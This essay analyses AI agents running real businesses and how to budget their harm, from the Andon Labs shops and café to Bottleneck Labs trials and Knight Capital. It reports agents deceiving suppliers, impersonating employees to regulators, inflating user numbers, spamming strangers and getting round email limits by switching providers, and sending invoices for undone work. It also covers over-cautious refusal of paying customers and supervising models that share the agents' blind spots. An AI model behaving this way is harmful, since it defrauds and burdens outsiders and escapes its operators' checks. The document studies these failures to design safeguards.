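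Prepayment limits losses and also helps the shop capture the upside. If a customer pays $100 upfront for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, the shop risks almost nothing by spending $15 to get it. The agent can then accept unusual requests without using the shop's own money to test demand.

The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes. But it changed the models, tools and instructions at the same time, and employees were tiring of pressing for deals, so it's impossible to tell from the profit record how much each contributed.

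Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and stop Claudius from being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

That shift could easily cancel the savings. A 25% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a full refund costs $20, so one extra refund offsets four refused discounts. A limit on discounts alone may lead the agent to be generous in other ways. A single budget for all concessions would have shown whether the shop was giving away less overall.

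Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. If two reviewers each miss half of all bad deals, a quarter get past both when their errors are independent, but half do when they miss the same ones. Shared failures would weaken the earlier calculation for two pilots in the same way.

The human check on purchases also left a gap, because an agent can create a liability without buying anything. One employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the difference. Both agents were ready to go ahead, although a price of $2 a pound would have cost the shop $540. A spending cap would not have counted this liability until payment was due. Another employee then told the agents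 that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

At this scale, people could still catch such mistakes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company could check almost every customer interaction by hand. The company already needed other language models to help monitor everything else the agents did.

### Reporters as customers

Once Anthropic's employees had largely lost interest in tricking the agent, the company gave a machine to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested both the original setup and the improved one. They persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that they got the entire inventory for free and the machine went bankrupt, having lost hundreds of dollars.

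This was a good use of a small stake. The office shop's profits had improved partly because customers had stopped pushing for bargains, and it took only a few hundred dollars to find out how much that mattered. The result justified another round with hostile customers and better defences, but it was much weaker evidence for running a larger business.

### A three-year lease in San Francisco

By the end of 2025, Andon Labs had concluded that the best models could run a vending machine profitably, according to technews. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* puts the limit for fitting out and stocking the shop at $100,000. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, chose the interior design and the merchandise and hired two people. Andon Labs signed the lease and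 helped with permits.

The lease costs about $7,500 a month, according to Good Morning America, which commits Andon Labs to about $270,000 over three years, or 2.7 times Luna's budget. The company can switch Luna off in a minute, but it would still owe the rent unless the landlord released it from the lease or someone else took over the space. The vending business had produced little evidence about costs on this scale. Seymour Cash's revenue target for one quarter was $15,000, while the shop's rent alone is $22,500 a quarter.

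Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought that unlikely. Early on, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. By September, the balance was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. At that rate, the remaining money would last less than eight months, while the lease had about two and a half years left.

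The $40,000 fall probably understates the loss. Five months' rent and the first $15,000 of stock come to $52,500 before wages. Unless sales covered the gap, Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs from outside Luna's account.

Some of Luna's mistakes would not have shown up in the balance. It paid female employees less and struggled with work schedules (SFist, *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles*, 2026). It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then listed them for sale. In August, it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). People reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, 2026).

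Human review protects workers and customers, but it would also make it hard to tell how much credit Luna deserved if the shop did well. An SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. One of the shop's clerks described the job as almost like running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. To measure Luna's contribution, Andon Labs could record what Luna proposed before anyone corrected it and estimate what each correction saved.

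The founders say they opened the shop to find out what current models can do and how they fail. Only a real shop could reveal some of these failures, and finding them is a fair reason to accept a loss, but it doesn't explain the length of the lease. Models improve whether or not Andon Labs rents a shop, and on the company's own trend line the best Vending-Bench 2 score rises by about $822 a month. A three-month lease at double the rent would have committed the company to $45,000 and left it free to try again with a better model.

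### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April, within days of the San Francisco shop, so Andon Labs had almost no trading record from the shop to learn from. The agent in charge, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself.

Mona managed much of the set-up. It arranged electricity and internet access, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured a permit for outdoor seating, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Human baristas made the coffee and served customers. An Andon Labs employee who lived nearby looked after the cash register and the technical equipment.

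Mona managed the café's ordering badly. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of it in view.

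By early May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of just over $21,000 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). If the sales went back into the same account, Mona had spent about $22,000. Much of that went to one-time set-up costs, so the early losses made the café's daily trading look worse than it was.

In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting stake of 300,000 (about $28,000). Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) calculates the loss at 93.8% in under three months. Exchange rates can't explain the large gap between the two starting figures, but extra money from Andon Labs could.

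By then, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the business. Mona now checked stock down to the box but had begun ordering too little. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable, and the barista said Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns.

The new model may have been more cautious, but it also took over when most of the money was gone. An agent with 6% of its stake left has good reason to stop buying, whichever model it runs on. If it stops buying buns, the café can't sell them, so a nearly exhausted budget can prevent the sales that would show the business is viable. Andon Labs could have separated the two explanations by restoring the original balance when it changed the model, or by running both models from the same starting point.

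*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, which left nothing for ingredients, wages or rent. The June balance could have lasted until November only if the café lost less than about 120 kronor ($11) a day on average. Much more likely, Andon Labs had added money or was paying some of the bills separately, and in either case the original budget did not cap the company's loss.

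The opening weeks had looked far better. The café took in 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. That is more than 3,100 kronor a day. Fewer than ten purchases a day would match it only if they averaged more than 310 kronor, about $33. Curiosity probably drew many of the first customers, and anyone judging the café by a two-week pilot would have mistaken it for lasting demand. Luna likewise wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, an account of the San Francisco shop after 13 days, that novelty brings people in once.

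The budget also left out the burden on people who had never agreed to take part. Mona included a sketch of a street it had never seen in its seating application to the police, who returned it for revision. It sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to correct its own orders. It also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, PYMNTS reports. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that such experiments take other people's time, and argues that a person should check any outgoing action that affects others. That check would have stopped the sketch and required little more than somebody's attention.

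### What the simulation missed

By late September 2026, GPT-5.5, the model in charge of the café in June, averaged $7,524 on Vending-Bench 2, and GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The real businesses went the other way:

| Business | Agent's model | Starting money | Later balance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-6 Astra | $500 | $15,515 | 1 simulated year |
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-5.5 | $500 | $7,524 | 1 simulated year |
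| Andon Market | Claude models | $100,000 | $60,000 | About 5 months |
| Andon Café | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor | 18,486 kronor | Under 3 months |

These results don't measure the same ability, because Gemini was in charge for much of the café's decline and a vending machine is a simpler business. But fixed costs explain a good deal of the gap. The simulated machine costs $2 a day, while the San Francisco shop's rent is about $250 a day. GPT-5.5's profit for a simulated year would not cover one month of that rent, and GPT-6 Astra's would cover about two months. Vending-Bench 2 also leaves the cost of running the model out of the score, although Andon Labs plots it separately. In the café, that cost could use up a day's revenue.

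The simulated machine also comes with customers. The simulation's rules determine how many buy at a given price, so a model can score well without working out why anyone would visit. Luna had to give people a reason to enter a shop full of board games, candles and assorted books. SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September and saw no other customers.

Physical details caused trouble that a test of buying and pricing wouldn't reveal. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Mona arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, but the driver had no key or door code. A barista would have known that nobody could open the door. The simulation doesn't include doors, so it couldn't expose this kind of mistake.

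A simulation can also reward behaviour that would harm a real business. Daily Sabah reports that an agent in the vending simulation promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Both can increase the final bank balance, the only thing Vending-Bench 2 scores. A real shop that did this could lose its customers or end up in court.

Andon Labs has added some of what it learned from real vending machines to its simulation. Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers that try to exploit the agent, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. This makes later tests more useful at little cost, but the simulation can include only problems somebody has already noticed.

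Unlike the original simulation, the real businesses have no human baseline. Many new cafés lose money at first, and a human manager with the same location, rent and budget might have lost some too. So although the balances show that these businesses were failing, we can't tell from them how much of the failure was the agent's fault.

### Opening the platform to others

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened its platform, Pion, to outside users through a waiting list. Pion lets people hand a business to agents with access to email, phones, banking and a web browser. Andon Labs also runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AIs devise their own businesses and compete for real profit. When Pion opened, both of the company's shops were losing money, and neither had passed a test of profitability that would justify wider use. According to technews, the company has seen its shops improve with each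 new model and expects better models to make them profitable.

The release could still be useful for research, because many businesses in different industries could teach researchers more than two high-rent shops can. If each business had its own small budget, the extra trials might also produce a rare success. But Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. In 2025, its staff could still read almost every conversation between a vending agent and a customer, but they could not do that for thousands of businesses. Monitoring models that shared the agents' blind spots, as Seymour Cash did, would miss many of the same mistakes.

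## Agents told to make money: small budgets and harm to outsiders

The Stockholm café wasted some of its suppliers' time, but Andon Labs bore most of the financial loss. An agent with a much smaller budget can do more harm to outsiders than to its owner, who loses a few hundred dollars while the agent pesters, or even bills, large numbers of strangers. This happened in 2026 in two trials by Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses.

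### One agent, $350 and a deadline

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first trial. An agent nicknamed Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took over GutCheck, a toilet-diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul had 24 hours, $350, an email account, an unrestricted computer and unlimited tokens.

Saul was instructed to grow the business as much as possible. In the full instructions, which appear in Chinese in 褚's article *GPT-5.6当老板* (2026), Saul was also told that this was the company's final review and that the company would close permanently unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly. Neither money left in the bank nor results after the deadline would count.

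Saul tried ordinary marketing first, but bot detection kept it off sites such as Reddit and login errors stopped it from buying adverts. It then sent large numbers of emails to people who had tried test versions of the app, and paid $99.50 for 50 testers to push up the user count. It also gave the testers an incentive to buy the app, so GutCheck would have been paying its own customers. In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

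GutCheck finished with 66 users, five more than at the start, and no new revenue. The paid testers had not begun by the deadline.

Saul's choices made some sense under those instructions. If leftover money is worthless, Saul loses nothing by spending $99.50 on testers, and any damage to the app's reputation would come too late to count. Some online commenters quoted by 褚 compared the rule's effect to an office spending its whole budget for fear of a cut next year. Others replied that pressure doesn't excuse deception, and that Saul could have said the task was impossible.

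The trial is weak evidence about whether a model can run a business. It was a single run with no comparison, and few human founders could reliably raise revenue in 24 hours. Saul also lost much of its time to faulty tools. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, and Chrome used up the computer's memory, which halted work for three hours.

### Seven agents and $12,431 in invoices

For the second trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, 72 hours, and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now" (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The agents had to invent their own businesses. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. The only income was $5 that one agent paid itself.

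An agent named Quinn, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit code that programmers publish on GitHub. It emailed free reports to the code's owners until it reached its email provider's limit, then bought a subscription to another provider and sent 113 more before that one blocked it too. Quinn then used Stripe, a payments company that emails invoices on a seller's behalf, to send strangers 50 invoices for work it had not done. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its reasoning log, Quinn questioned whether this was too aggressive, then concluded that a free audit made the invoice a legitimate sales technique.

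Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected email addresses from a forum thread where people were looking for work and offered to rewrite their CVs for a fee. One job seeker complained of getting about three emails a day. When a provider's limit stopped this agent from sending more email, it also switched to Stripe invoices to reach the same people, and sent $81 worth.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after people complained, and voided the invoices. Nobody had paid, so recipients lost no money, but they did lose the time they spent on the messages. If each email took half a minute to read and delete, the total would be about 23 hours, worth about $700 at $30 an hour. That is nearly twice what the agents spent from their accounts.

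The seven agents stayed well within the loss cap, spending only $360 of their $2,100. But Quinn's invoices totaled 41 times its $300 stake, and a spending cap could not have stopped them because invoices bring money in.

The cap also excluded computing, which cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. This brought Bottleneck Labs' total spending to about $3,160, 50% more than it had put in the agents' accounts. The company puts Saul's loss at $447, although the cash balance fell by only $99.50. Computing probably accounts for most of the difference.

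A designer could put these costs under the cap by charging tokens to the agent's account, but an agent that must earn its own running costs may respond to a tighter budget by sending more requests to strangers. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes agents from a startup called iLands that have to earn money to buy more tokens. They emailed the writer half a dozen times in two days, offering to do his research. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the agents did useless tasks and then begged for money.

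### Fifteen businesses and a winner with no sales

Andon Labs set stricter rules for Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), whose results it published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business. The agents could not approach strangers who hadn't contacted them first, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

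All 15 businesses lost money. Each cost in this table is the model's revenue plus its losses, as Andon Labs and Faisal report them.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Costs | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Astra came first because businesses were ranked by average profit. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and filed 21 requests for human help, which the trial did not allow. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule very strictly.

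Claude came much closer to having a working business. Its best seller, a service that made funeral programmes, took in $338 but also had the largest loss of the 15, at $503. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's adverts bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same costs and average sale, Claude would have taken in about $1,640 and lost about $14 per business. This estimate is optimistic because extra orders would have cost something to fulfil, but it suggests that Claude's main problem was persuading visitors to buy.

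These losses also exclude the cost of computing. At the hourly cost in the Bottleneck Labs trial, computing would have cost each business about $430, more than the reported loss of every business except the funeral service. The true figures could be quite different because the models and their workloads differed.

### Why a short trial rewards doing nothing

An agent that spent nothing would have outscored all 15 businesses. That is a fault in the scoring, because a new business usually has to spend money before it earns any.

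Suppose it costs $200 to launch a business, which has a 10% chance of succeeding. A success earns $10 a day and a failure earns nothing. After three days, the average result is

0.1 × $30 − $200 = −$197

After a year it is

0.1 × $3,650 − $200 = $165

Launching is a good investment, but it takes 200 days to break even on average. After three days, a launch that will eventually succeed has lost $170 and one that will fail has lost $200, so both rank below an agent that did nothing.

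In Alpha Arena, ranking by profit favoured agents that gambled, because a leveraged trade can pay off within hours. Here the same kind of ranking favours caution, because few new businesses pay off in three days. A longer trial reduces this bias towards caution. Andon Labs also scores its vending simulation on the final balance, but a simulated year gives investments time to pay off, and the machine's daily fee makes an idle agent lose money.

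Astra may have been cautious for reasons other than the scoring. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, which suggests a more general reluctance to act. In the second Bottleneck Labs trial, where agents were told to make as much money as possible, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

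A better score would add what the business is worth when the trial ends:

score = change in cash + max(0, V)

V is the business's expected profit after the trial, given the trial's results. It is never below zero because the owner can close a business that is expected to lose money. In the example, if V covers the following year and three days are enough to tell a success from a failure, a success scores $3,480 and a failure scores −$200. The average is $168, so launching now is better than doing nothing.

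A failure can be useful too, if it changes what somebody does next. If nine other agents were about to launch the same idea, learning that it fails would save them $1,800, and the score could credit the first agent with part of that saving. Astra would have earned little of this credit, because its results show almost nothing about whether any one of its ideas could have worked. Claude's costs came to about $156 per sale, and at that rate a business that spent $89 would have had a more than even chance of making no sales.

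Somebody has to estimate V, and an agent can inflate whatever the estimate is based on. Bottleneck Labs asked Saul for growth, and Saul tried to buy users. The estimate should therefore come from someone other than the agent and count only customers who paid with their own money. Andon Labs could also keep a few randomly chosen businesses running for several months to check the estimates.

Neither trial had quite the right rule for unspent money. Bottleneck Labs made it worthless, which gave Saul a reason to spend on almost anything. MMM-Bench sensibly counted it in full, but gave no credit for what the agent's spending might bring later.

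### Who has too little to lose

Even a perfect measure of profit would leave out the people who received Quinn's invoices. Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies to whoever deploys the agent, since an operator has little reason to prevent harm beyond what victims could collect. The operator will choose the precautions that minimise

cost of precautions + P(harm) × min(H, A)

where H is the size of the harm and A is the most that victims could collect.

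Suppose an agent's messages have a 10% chance of causing $12,000 of harm, and a person could review them for $400, which would halve that chance. The review prevents $600 of harm on average, more than it costs. But for an operator who can lose only $300, the review reduces the expected loss by just $15. If operators are liable for all the harm their agents cause, the review is worth paying for only if they can lose at least $8,000. If they are liable only for negligence, which here means skipping the review, then doing the review removes their liability, and it is worth paying for if they can lose at least $4,000. A negligence rule therefore gives operators who can lose between $4,000 and $8,000 a reason to pay for the review that full liability does not, but neither rule does so for the operator with $300.

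An operator can lose more than the agent's $300. If Quinn's invoices had cost people money, they could have tried to recover it from Bottleneck Labs. An operator could come closer to capping its losses at $300 by putting each agent in a separate company with no other assets, if the courts respected the arrangement. Staying anonymous would also limit the operator's losses. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asks whom you would sue if an agent sold you faulty goods or ran off with your deposit.

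Even a rich and easily identified operator can escape liability when each victim loses very little, because people don't hire lawyers over half a minute lost to an email. In the example, if there is only a 50% chance that victims pursue their claim, the review saves the operator at most $300, so it isn't worth $400 to the operator, however rich.

An agent has no savings for a court to take, and its instructions may never mention that its operator could be sued. Its behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and the tools it can use, so liability affects the agent only if it leads the operator to change one of these.

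Changing the instructions may not be enough. The threat of closure probably made Saul's behaviour worse, but models also deceive people when they have no imminent deadline. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models each had a simulated year to make as much money as they could, and all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An operator with plenty to lose could still deploy such a model, and bad instructions could lead even a careful model to do harm.

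### Rules, insurance and liability

Conduct rules can prevent harm that is too small or too scattered for anyone to sue over. MMM-Bench forbade cold outreach, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads. This doesn't prove the rule kept the agents from sending spam, because they also ran on newer models and had more money than the agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials.

A rule covers only conduct that somebody thought to forbid, and an agent might break it. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to give a false birth date. Rules can also prevent useful contact. Saul asked the founder of a patient support group for permission to promote GutCheck there. The founder agreed, and when the site's bot check blocked Saul, he agreed to post about it himself. Quinn persuaded one programmer to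 try its free audit, and the programmer publicly called it useful. A small allowance of first messages, with no follow-up unless the recipient replies, would allow this kind of approach but prevent thousands of emails.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the operator, who often knows most about the agent. It works best when the loss is large and the victim can find the operator and prove what happened. A deposit would make the threat of liability credible for small operators. Under full liability in the example, a deposit of $8,000 is enough to make the review worth paying for. Locking up that sum for three days at 5% interest costs about $3, so the deposit would hardly discourage a short trial by anyone who has the money, but it would exclude people who don't, including some with good ideas.

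Insurance can let those people take part if the insurer can check their precautions. A policy covering the $12,000 harm would have to cost $1,200 on average without the review and $600 with it. The review costs $400, so an operator who does it saves $200 overall. If the insurer can't tell whether the review took place, it has to charge every operator the same, and one who paid for the review is $400 worse off than one who didn't.

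Insurers would also struggle to set the price. Two of the seven agents in the second Bottleneck Labs trial sent unsolicited invoices. Even if those seven were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 71% (95% confidence interval). An insurer would price out many harmless agents if it charged for the top of that range and could go bankrupt if it charged for the bottom.

An operator can charge harm to outsiders against the agent's own risk budget without waiting for insurers or courts. If each cold email cost the agent $1 and each uninvited invoice cost its face value, a $300 stake would cover 300 emails or six of Quinn's smallest invoices. The charge would have to apply whichever service sent the message, or an agent could avoid it by changing providers. The $1 is a guess, but the operator could start high and lower the charge if recipients welcomed the messages.

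## Limits checked before an action takes effect: Knight Capital and fleets of agents

An agent's harm budget limits harm only if something blocks the agent's next action when the budget runs out. In 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted trades were accumulating, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Researchers now propose checking every action of an AI agent against a budget before the action takes effect, and sharing one budget across a fleet of agents.

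### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to an incomplete software update.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would not stop if anything switched it on. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the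 setting that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Knight had installed the code in stages over several days. But the programme had not started, so Knight probably learned nothing from the stages about how the servers would handle the programme's orders.

On 1 August, the programme's orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and the server kept trading long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short.

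Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the old version is a standard response to a bad release, but here it made the harm worse, as pulling over did in the Cruise case.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors trading those stocks got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

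### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had several limits and warnings, but none of them could halt the router:

- The $2 million limit applied to an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Exceeding it had no automatic effect.
- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.
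- A price check blocked orders too far from the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.
- Other checks examined orders before they reached the router. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set these up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

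The speed of the trading made an automatic stop essential. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. The table is calculated as if these positions grew at a steady rate and the loss stayed at that percentage throughout.

| Time until trading stops | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
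| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. The loss from an early stop might have been smaller than the table suggests, because Knight's own trading would have had less time to move prices.

An automatic stop at the $2 million limit would sometimes have blocked legitimate trading, because the account also held ordinary positions. But if each false alarm had cost Knight $500,000 in lost business, it could have had about 900 of them before losing as much as it did that morning.

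A small failure limits later losses only if somebody looks for the same weakness elsewhere. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices. The firm fixed that system but did not check more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a comparable gap in cybersecurity tests of its AI models, where people relied on a nonexistent barrier to internet access.

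### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that brokers must systematically limit the financial exposure that comes from direct access to the markets. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to do the following:

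- reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others;
- send trading reports to surveillance staff immediately.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so it can't let customers manage the limits on their own trading. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

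In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement of the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

The rule doesn't set the amount of the limit. SEC staff leave that to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. An automatic limit can therefore still be far too high. On the assumptions in the table, a $1 billion limit would have let Knight's router run for nearly seven minutes and lose $69 million. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has found firms setting unreasonable limits.

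### One budget for a fleet of agents

Spending caps on AI agents usually apply to each agent separately. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that a fleet also needs a limit on the total, like the one the market access rule requires of brokers. They call this limit an irreversibility budget because it counts residual loss instead of the amount spent.

In their example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will tolerate $250,000 of residual loss in a day. A supplier then announces a price rise, and every agent sensibly decides to buy immediately. If each placed one order at its cap, the fleet would spend $2.5 million. If the company had to reverse those orders and recovered 75% of the money, it would lose $625,000, even though no agent had exceeded its limit.

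The irreversibility budget adds a check outside the agents' control:

1. When an agent proposes an action, separate software identifies the type of action and looks up a price for its residual loss. The agent has no say in the price.
2. The software adds this price to the amounts already spent or reserved in three accounts, one for the agent, one for the group of tasks it belongs to and one for the company.
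3. If any account would go over its budget, the software refuses the action or refers it to a person.
4. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three accounts. It confirms the charge when the action goes through and releases the money if the agent cancels.

Without the reservation, two agents could check the balance at the same moment, find $10,000 left and both spend it. Knight's position limits had a similar flaw because they didn't count outstanding orders.

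Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation, with 300 runs of each version. A typical purchase costs about $15,000, and the company recovers an average of 75% of the price when it reverses one. The software charges 52% of the price to the budget, because the company would lose more than that on only one purchase in 20. A $15,000 purchase uses up $7,800, so the $250,000 budget covers about 32 of them. Reversing all 32 would lose the company an average of $3,750 each, or $120,000 in total. That is 48% of the budget, and the simulation gave the same figure.

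| Number of agents | Average loss with individual caps, as a multiple of the tolerance | With the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With 1,000 agents and individual caps, the average loss is about $12 million. A pilot with ten agents would not have revealed the problem, because ten agents can't buy enough to exceed the tolerance.

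A company could instead divide the $250,000 equally, giving each of the 50 agents $5,000. That wouldn't cover the $7,800 charge for a typical purchase, so most agents could do very little. A shared budget lets a few agents make large purchases while the others need none of it.

The shared budget also limits an attacker who splits one large payment into many small ones, because the charge depends on the money at risk and not on the number of payments. In the simulation, individual caps let through a whole $1.5 million transfer in pieces, while the shared budget let through $459,000.

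Checking every action need not be slow. In a test on one computer, a reservation and its confirmation took 2.6 microseconds, and the software could handle a few hundred thousand a second, far more than the roughly 1,500 trades a second that Knight's router made. But the test kept the accounts in memory and had no backup. A real system would have to save each charge and keep several computers in agreement, or they could each approve spending the same money.

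### Circuit breakers and refused purchases

A circuit breaker is simpler. It stops all activity once measured losses reach a limit, much as Bing's system shut down damaging experiments. In the purchasing simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the circuit breaker measured them instantly. When the measurements arrived 50 steps late, losses ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than the 2.4 with individual caps alone. The rush of purchases lasted only 50 of the simulation's 1,000 steps, so it was over by the time the circuit breaker acted.

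Circuit breakers suit websites because each failed request does little harm and engineers can detect failures quickly. Unlike a budget of estimated losses, they also respond to losses that nobody predicted, such as those from a forgotten piece of code. A company could use both, with the budget blocking actions whose estimated losses are too high and the circuit breaker stopping the fleet if the estimates are wrong.

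The shared budget prevented overspending by allowing only about 14% of the purchases proposed during the rush, though it had allowed all the routine purchases beforehand. The simulation's settings imply about 125 proposals during the rush, so the software would have refused about 107. Once the budget ran out, the software also blocked routine purchases until the next period.

The refused purchases may have been good ones. Suppose buying before a real price rise saves 10%, while buying on a false alarm means reversing the order and losing 25%. Buying is then worthwhile on average if the alert is right more than about 71% of the time. If it was right this time, the company would have missed about $160,000 in savings because of the refusals. The simulation counts potential losses but not the savings from a purchase, so it cannot show whether the limit prevented more in losses than it gave up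 in savings.

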